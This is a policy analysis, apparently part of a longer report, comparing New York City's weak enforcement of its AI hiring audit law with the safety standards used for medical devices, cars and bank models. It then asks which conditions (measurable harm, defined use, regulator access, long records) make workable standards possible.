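The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law for the period from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline never reached the department responsible. Hoodline (2026) reported that the department received only two complaints about such tools during the audit period.

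The Comptroller's staff also checked the department's review of 32 companies that had published audits. The department had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way employers had posted the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which probably explains part of the difference. The rest may be because the rules leave so much to the auditor's judgement. The comparison covers only companies that had published audits, so it does not show how many others should have.

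In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), the department's commissioner at the time had already told the City Council that the bias audit was an "undefined concept" when the law passed. The commissioner also said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the task.

The department replied to the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which carries out the audits that the law requires and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

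### What changed in 2026

The department now has a more assertive commissioner, Samuel Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new research and analytics division and that the mayor has expanded its budget and staff. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes a strategy that relies heavily on enforcing existing laws, which could include this one.

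New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not change Local Law 144. A bill introduced in the spring would create an office to take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement. Better enforcement should produce more audits and fewer careless ones, but a tool with a ratio of 0.67 would still comply once the employer using it had published the figure.

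### A self-certification with a borrowed catalogue

Without an official pass mark, a developer can look for criteria elsewhere. Autischer and colleagues took criteria for their facial emotion recognition system from the Fraunhofer catalogue, a detailed questionnaire that calls for evidence on each criterion. The system classifies faces as showing anger, fear, calm or surprise.

The original version had an accuracy of about 54%, which seemed tolerable. Technical tests showed that its average confidence was about 27%, barely above the 25% that would result from rating four emotions equally likely. An auditor who read only the documentation would have missed this. The rebuilt version reached 68% accuracy and 79% confidence.

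The new version met a minimum accuracy of 60%, but Autischer and colleagues do not explain why 60% is enough. They also judged a gap of nearly eight percentage points between racial groups acceptable. Accuracy for people over 70 was only 46%. They did not fix this because they could not find more training data and older people were not the main audience for the art installation, but they said it would have to be fixed before the system could be certified for other uses. This is sensible for an art installation, but a vendor could use the same reasoning to excuse poor results for any group it did not consider its main market.

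Meeting the catalogue's criteria did not establish legal conformity, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard. The AI Act also places emotion recognition under biometrics, so a provider with no harmonised standards or common specifications to follow could not certify itself.

### Who audits the system and who pays

Under Local Law 144, the employer or the vendor chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor cannot work for either or hold a financial interest in them, but evidently can depend on them for repeat business. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors, and the three busiest wrote more than half of the reports. One auditor declared that tools "passed" even where demographic data were missing for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

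A field experiment on pollution suggests how much the way auditors are paid can matter. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes how Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this system for a random group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others re-measure some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

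Some auditors in Gujarat reported dishonestly despite an agreed pass mark, but a second inspector could detect this by repeating the measurement and comparing it with the same limit. An auditor who is free to choose the data and method for testing an AI system can produce a flattering result without reporting anything false.

Auditors also have difficulty getting access to the systems they audit. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that New York's rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers usually rent the software, so neither they nor their auditors can normally inspect its training data or inner workings. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio from a spreadsheet of past results, but cannot use it to find out why women rank lower. To find out, the auditor would at least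 need to run altered CVs through the system, and perhaps to examine the training data.

Auditors also complain about the rules. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for the audit firm Eticas, built software to carry out the city's required tests. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) lists the problems they found with the data requirements, the range of groups covered, the metrics and the reliability of the data.

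### Britain's attempt to build a profession

The British government has tried to improve the auditors before the standards are ready. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) promotes "assurance", a broad term for measuring and evaluating AI systems and communicating how far people can trust them. Under the plan, a group of professional bodies, companies and others would write a voluntary code of ethics, followed by a skills framework and an account of the information auditors need from their clients. These could later support a professional certificate or register. The government thought it too early to accredit firms that assess AI systems, partly because the standards they would work to were still immature. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

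The most developed part of the British system is the accreditation of ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, who audit how a company manages AI, not the AI systems themselves. It still seems possible to sell an audit of an AI system in Britain without holding a licence or joining a register. A code of ethics could discourage an auditor from calling a random-number test an audit, but two skilled and honest auditors could still disagree about whether 0.67 is acceptable.

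### Misleading labels or the beginnings of a standard

Critics say such audits mislead the public, and there are several examples from New York. When New York's law took effect, some news reports said companies would have to prove their software free from bias. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor whose audit had supposedly ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the published version omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another audit, which used only test data, marked every result in green as "clear".

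Supporters of early audits reply that a committee cannot write a good standard for something nobody has tried. The city left its rules on test data open so that best practices could develop. The published audits have revealed problems that a future committee could address. For example, 54% of them contained an impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible under the city's definition. This happened because auditors disagreed about which group to use for comparison. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive, a standard format, version numbers for the tools and a ban on overwriting old audits. A standards body could adopt all of these without agreeing on a pass mark.

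There is less evidence that audits improve just by being repeated. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023, and nearly all of those used the same auditor and type of data as before. Collecting and comparing the reports took the researchers hundreds of hours. The city could have avoided this by requiring employers to file them in one place.

Testifying for the US Chamber of Commerce on other city AI bills, Tomkowitz (2026) argued in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* that standards should come before enforcement. That is reasonable for fines that depend on a test result. But it is a poor reason to delay publishing audit results, because a committee would then have to choose a pass mark without knowing what existing tools achieve.

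Repeated audits can lead to a standard if auditors use a common method and someone collects the results and revises the rules. New York required publication without a common method, so it got many figures that nobody can safely compare. The city could require a common method now and, until it sets a threshold, forbid employers and vendors from saying that a tool has passed. If a rejected applicant saw a figure of 0.67 for the job she applied for, she could take it to a lawyer, but a green "clear" would probably persuade her that there was nothing to ask about.

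## Fields with established safety standards

Standards for medical devices and cars specify many safeguards in detail. For example, a laboratory that tests a home blood-pressure monitor can look up the pass mark, whereas New York's auditors have no pass mark to apply. American regulators have also issued guidance on banks' statistical models since at least 1997. The standards and guidance in all three fields still leave important choices to the firm, and they don't fit AI well.

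### Medical devices

ISO 14971, the main standard on risk management for medical devices, requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but lets them choose the levels. The draft European standard on AI risk, prEN 18228, has nearly the same wording. A device manufacturer still has much less freedom than the vendor of the applicant-ranking system, because other rules cover what ISO 14971 leaves open.

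One source of limits is the standards for particular devices. IEC 60601-1, on electrical equipment, normally allows no more than 10 millionths of an ampere to leak through a part that touches the heart. ISO 81060-2, on automatic blood-pressure monitors, settles all five choices that a test method has to make:

| Choice | What ISO 81060-2 requires in its general test |
|---|---|
| Population | At least 30% men and 30% women, with minimum shares of people with high and low blood pressure |
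| Conditions | People at rest, with two trained observers taking comparison readings by stethoscope |
| Measure | The difference between the monitor's reading and the observers' |
| Sample size | At least 85 people, normally with three readings each |
| Main pass mark | An average error of at most 5 mmHg, with a standard deviation of at most 8 mmHg |

A manufacturer could write in its risk file that an average error of 10 mmHg is acceptable, but its monitor would fail this test.

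Other figures come from custom, and the AI Act sets no equivalent. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) reports that factories validating the inspection of high-risk devices typically aim for 95% confidence that it catches at least 99% of defects. To meet that target, the inspection must catch 299 defective items in a row.

Numerical limits can still miss harm to a particular group. The standard for pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, limits the typical error across all the volunteers in a test. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared hospital patients' oximeter readings with blood tests. When the oximeter reading seemed acceptable, the blood test showed dangerously low oxygen for 11.7% of readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients.

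In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI medical devices before sale, mostly through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In the EU, notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk devices. After release, manufacturers must report serious incidents. The FDA publishes these reports in a database, and European authorities publish manufacturers' notices about corrective action.

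### Approving changes in advance

AI complicates this system because developers often retrain their models, and a new FDA submission for every significant update would be slow. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can get planned changes approved along with the original device. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the changes, how it will develop and test them, and their likely impact.

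Suppose a company sells software that flags possible tumours on lung scans, and wants to retrain it for new brands of scanner. Its plan might work like this:

1. The company describes the change, which is retraining on images from the new scanners.
2. It specifies a test on 1,000 scans that the developers have never used. The new version must find at least 92% of the tumours without raising more false alarms than the old one.
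3. It considers what could go wrong. The new version might do worse on older scanners, so the company will repeat the test on those.
4. The FDA reviews the plan and can object to the 92% or to the choice of scans.
5. If a retrained version finds 94% and meets the other conditions, the company can release it without another submission.

The company could not use the plan to release a version that found only 90%. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, notes that a company needs a new submission if a change is outside the plan or cannot meet the plan's acceptance criteria. A version that also checked for tuberculosis would be outside this plan. The guidance is not binding, but it is based on a provision that Congress added to medical device law in 2022.

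The company proposes its own pass mark, as Vendor B does, but has to persuade a regulator first. The AI Act also lets providers plan changes in advance, but the ranking vendor assesses itself, so no outsider would approve its plan.

### Recalls and weak evidence

FDA review does not guarantee that anyone has tested a device on patients. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found reports of clinical performance studies for about half of the AI devices at the time of authorisation. Only 2% of those studies were randomised trials, and fewer than a third included results by sex.

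*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) linked only 34 devices to registered trials. Three of those trials measured outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or serious illness. The researchers found the trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, so they may have missed some. They also blame the 510(k) route, because a device with little evidence can serve as the comparison for the next one.

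Weak evidence for AI medical devices may lead to more recalls, but the link is uncertain. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation, after adjusting for the type of company, the year and the medical specialty.

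*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study of 903 devices, found a similar difference in the raw figures. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. But they had also recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. After adjusting for this and other differences, the researchers estimated a typical device's risk of recall within a year at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost entirely. Clinical studies probably help, but Lee and colleagues' figure may partly reflect the kinds of device that lacked them.

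Ren and colleagues also found that the most common problem among recalled devices was with how they were used, including cases where people did not use the software as the manufacturer expected. A review before sale can easily miss such problems, just as a test of the ranking system cannot show how much time a recruiter will spend on each CV. The researchers could detect this pattern because the FDA publishes lists of authorised devices, recalls and incidents, but nobody publishes a comparable list of hiring systems and complaints about them.

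### How ISO 26262 rates a hazard

ISO 26262 deals with faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 for no injuries to S3 for life-threatening or fatal ones.
- Exposure measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. It runs from E0 to E4, which covers situations that take up more than 10% of driving time.
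- Controllability runs from C0 to C3. A hazard is C1 if at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 if fewer could.

Suppose a fault makes the steering turn sharply by itself on a motorway. People could die, so severity is S3. Many cars spend more than a tenth of their driving time on motorways, so exposure is E4. Few drivers could correct the steering in time, so controllability is C3. The standard's table gives this combination the highest safety rating, D.

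When none of the three ratings is zero, adding them gives the same answer as the table. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, the company's ordinary quality management is enough.

| Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering turns sharply on a motorway | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
| Steering pulls slightly to one side on a motorway | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | B |
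| Steering turns sharply while parking | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 | A |

The rating determines how strict the safeguards must be. For a D rating, the usual target is fewer than one random hardware failure that violates the safety goal per 100 million hours of operation. The standard also recommends stricter design and test methods and requires people independent of the development team to assess the work.

The manufacturer assigns the ratings, so two companies can disagree about how many drivers would keep control. ISO 26262 is voluntary, but carmakers commonly require their suppliers to follow it. American manufacturers certify their own cars against federal safety rules, and the federal regulator can order a recall. European authorities approve each type of vehicle before sale.

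The controllability scale puts a figure on how reliably people can prevent harm, which the rules on human oversight of AI leave vague. In an earlier example, a recruiter caught 14 of 20 planted mistakes in a ranking, or 70%. A hazard that only 70% of drivers could handle would be rated C3, and its designers could not rely on the driver as a strong safeguard.

### Automated driving and learned components

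ISO 26262 addresses dangers caused by faults, but an automated car can kill someone even when every part works as designed. In 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

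ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise in situations the design handles badly. Developers reduce the danger in the situations they know about and search for ones they have not thought of. They set their own criteria for deciding when the remaining risk is acceptable.

The American safety organisation UL published UL 4600 in 2020 for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The developer must write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. The standard lists many points for the argument to cover and requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't set a minimum level of driving performance.

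ISO/PAS 8800, which applies to components that learn from data, followed in December 2024. An engineer can trace a braking rule to a particular piece of code, but what a neural network classifies as a pedestrian depends largely on its training images, so the document covers data selection, training, testing and monitoring in use. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish with less consensus than a full standard.

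All three documents leave more to the developer than ISO 26262 does. But a committee can set a pass mark for automated driving if the use is narrow enough. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, initially covered systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 60 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. When another car cuts in, the system must avoid any collision that a competent and careful human driver could avoid. The regulation's model of that driver includes a 0.75-second delay before braking.

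### Bank models

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* for models that banks use to approve loans, value investments and measure risk. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the incentive, competence and influence to get a model changed.

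Under the guidance, before a bank used a model to approve loans, people who had not built the model and had no stake in the result would check its design and data. The bank would then compare the model's predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 3% of borrowers would default and 6% did, the bank would have to find out why. It would also count how often loan officers overrode the model, since frequent overrides suggest that a model needs revision. A badly deficient model should be rejected. The regulators' examiners could inspect all of this, but each bank set its own threshold for acceptable error.

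The agencies replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps validation and effective challenge but is narrower and less demanding:

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model risk | Adverse consequences of wrong or misused results, such as financial loss or a damaged reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Banks | All that the two agencies supervised, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
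| Review of each model | At least once a year | As often as the model and its use warrant |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |
| Ignoring the guidance | Could fall short of "supervisory expectations" | Brings no supervisory criticism in itself |

Regulators can still act if poor management of models breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. The last change is also smaller than it looks, because the agencies already adopted a rule in 2021 that examiners would not criticise banks merely for departing from guidance.

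The guidance still covers conventional credit-scoring models and other AI that is neither generative nor agentic, but it does not cover a language model that a bank uses to read loan applications. OCC (2026) announced that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, and withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for AI. The framework covers credit decisions and suggests stricter controls where a failure would have worse consequences, however simple the technology (OCC, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that it creates no enforceable requirements. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own questions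 and risk tiers. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants federal regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

Even the 2011 guidance was mainly meant to protect banks. A model that wrongly refused thousands of reliable borrowers could pass validation if the loans it approved performed as predicted.

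### Four explanations

These fields may have workable standards because harm can be measured, the use is well defined, a regulator has access, or there are decades of data on what goes wrong. The table compares them with three uses of AI that mostly lack such standards.

| | Measurable harm | Defined use | Regulator with access | Long record of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but short for AI |
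| Road vehicles | Yes | Yes, except for some automated driving | Yes | Yes, but short for automated driving |
| Bank models | Yes, for the bank's losses | Mostly | Yes | Yes, for approved loans |
| Hiring | Partly | Mostly | Usually only after a complaint | Little |
| Welfare | Partly | Mostly | Varies | In some programmes |
| Credit | Partly | Yes | At banks, less so at other lenders | Yes, for approved loans |

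Some fields have safety standards largely because their harms can be measured. Doctors can check a blood-pressure monitor against a reading taken with a stethoscope, and a crash leaves a damaged car. An employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, and a lender never learns whether a refused borrower would have repaid, so hiring and lending systems produce evidence of mistaken approvals but not of mistaken rejections. Measurable harm doesn't always lead to prompt regulation, however. The harm pulse oximeters caused Black patients was measurable for years before the rules took proper account of it.

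A defined use matters most for general-purpose AI. The bank regulators left generative and agentic models out of their guidance, and Regulation No. 157 could use a numerical benchmark partly because it initially covered only a few kinds of road. But the lack of a defined use does not explain the missing standards in hiring, since ranking applicants for a customer service job is about as well defined as looking for tumours on a lung scan.

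Giving regulators access to firms' systems seems to help them enforce limits more than set them. Bank examiners could inspect models and data in detail, yet their guidance never limited how many good borrowers a model could wrongly refuse. ISO 26262, a car safety standard, has numerical targets even though it is voluntary and American regulators do not approve cars before sale. But without access, an outsider cannot tell whether a firm has met a limit, as the search for hiring audits in New York showed.

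Decades of accident data may explain why ISO 26262 is more exact than UL 4600, which was written when there were few driverless cars to study. Regulation No. 157 is a partial exception because it uses a careful human driver as the benchmark, which avoided waiting for a long record of automated driving. A standard for hiring could use human recruiters in the same way, but somebody would first have to measure how often they reject good applicants.

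Measurable harm and access seem to be the most important conditions, but three fields are too few to separate their effects, especially because most of the conditions occur together. By this comparison, hiring lacks routine access and evidence about rejected applicants. Credit mainly lacks evidence about refused borrowers. Welfare varies too much between countries and programmes to draw a single conclusion.

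### The data and laws that already exist

Hiring, welfare and credit already have some relevant data and rules. In US credit, for example, lenders know which borrowers repaid, and most mortgage lenders must report their decisions with each applicant's race and sex. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending and entitles applicants who are refused credit to specific reasons.

Welfare has perhaps the best example. In the US food assistance programme, SNAP, states recheck a random sample of cases every month, and federal reviewers check some of their work. States also check samples of refusals and terminations. In the 2024 financial year, overpayments and underpayments together came to 10.9% of benefits. From October 2027, a state with a payment error rate of 6% or more will generally have to pay part of the benefits itself. Because the samples are random, they avoid a fault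 in many fraud-detection systems, which are trained only on data about people officials already suspected.

Researchers can measure discrimination in hiring without an employer's cooperation. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). Applications with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to get a response than those with distinctively white names. A standard could require vendors of ranking software to run the name-changing test described earlier, which measures discrimination in much the same way at lower cost.

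These examples suggest that standards need not wait for decades of new data. Discrimination law is a weaker substitute for a standard, because it seldom specifies how large a gap between groups is tolerable, and it depends on enforcement. In July 2025, for example, the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for unjustified unequal effects in lending. SNAP's error rate combines mistakes by staff, applicants and software, so it cannot by itself show whether a particular AI system works.

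Credit is closest to having what a committee would need, at least for banks. A welfare agency could provide this by copying SNAP's random checks and recording which decisions involved AI. Employers would have to do more, because the random sample of low-ranked applications suggested earlier would show only who looks suitable on paper. They would also have to interview some of those applicants.
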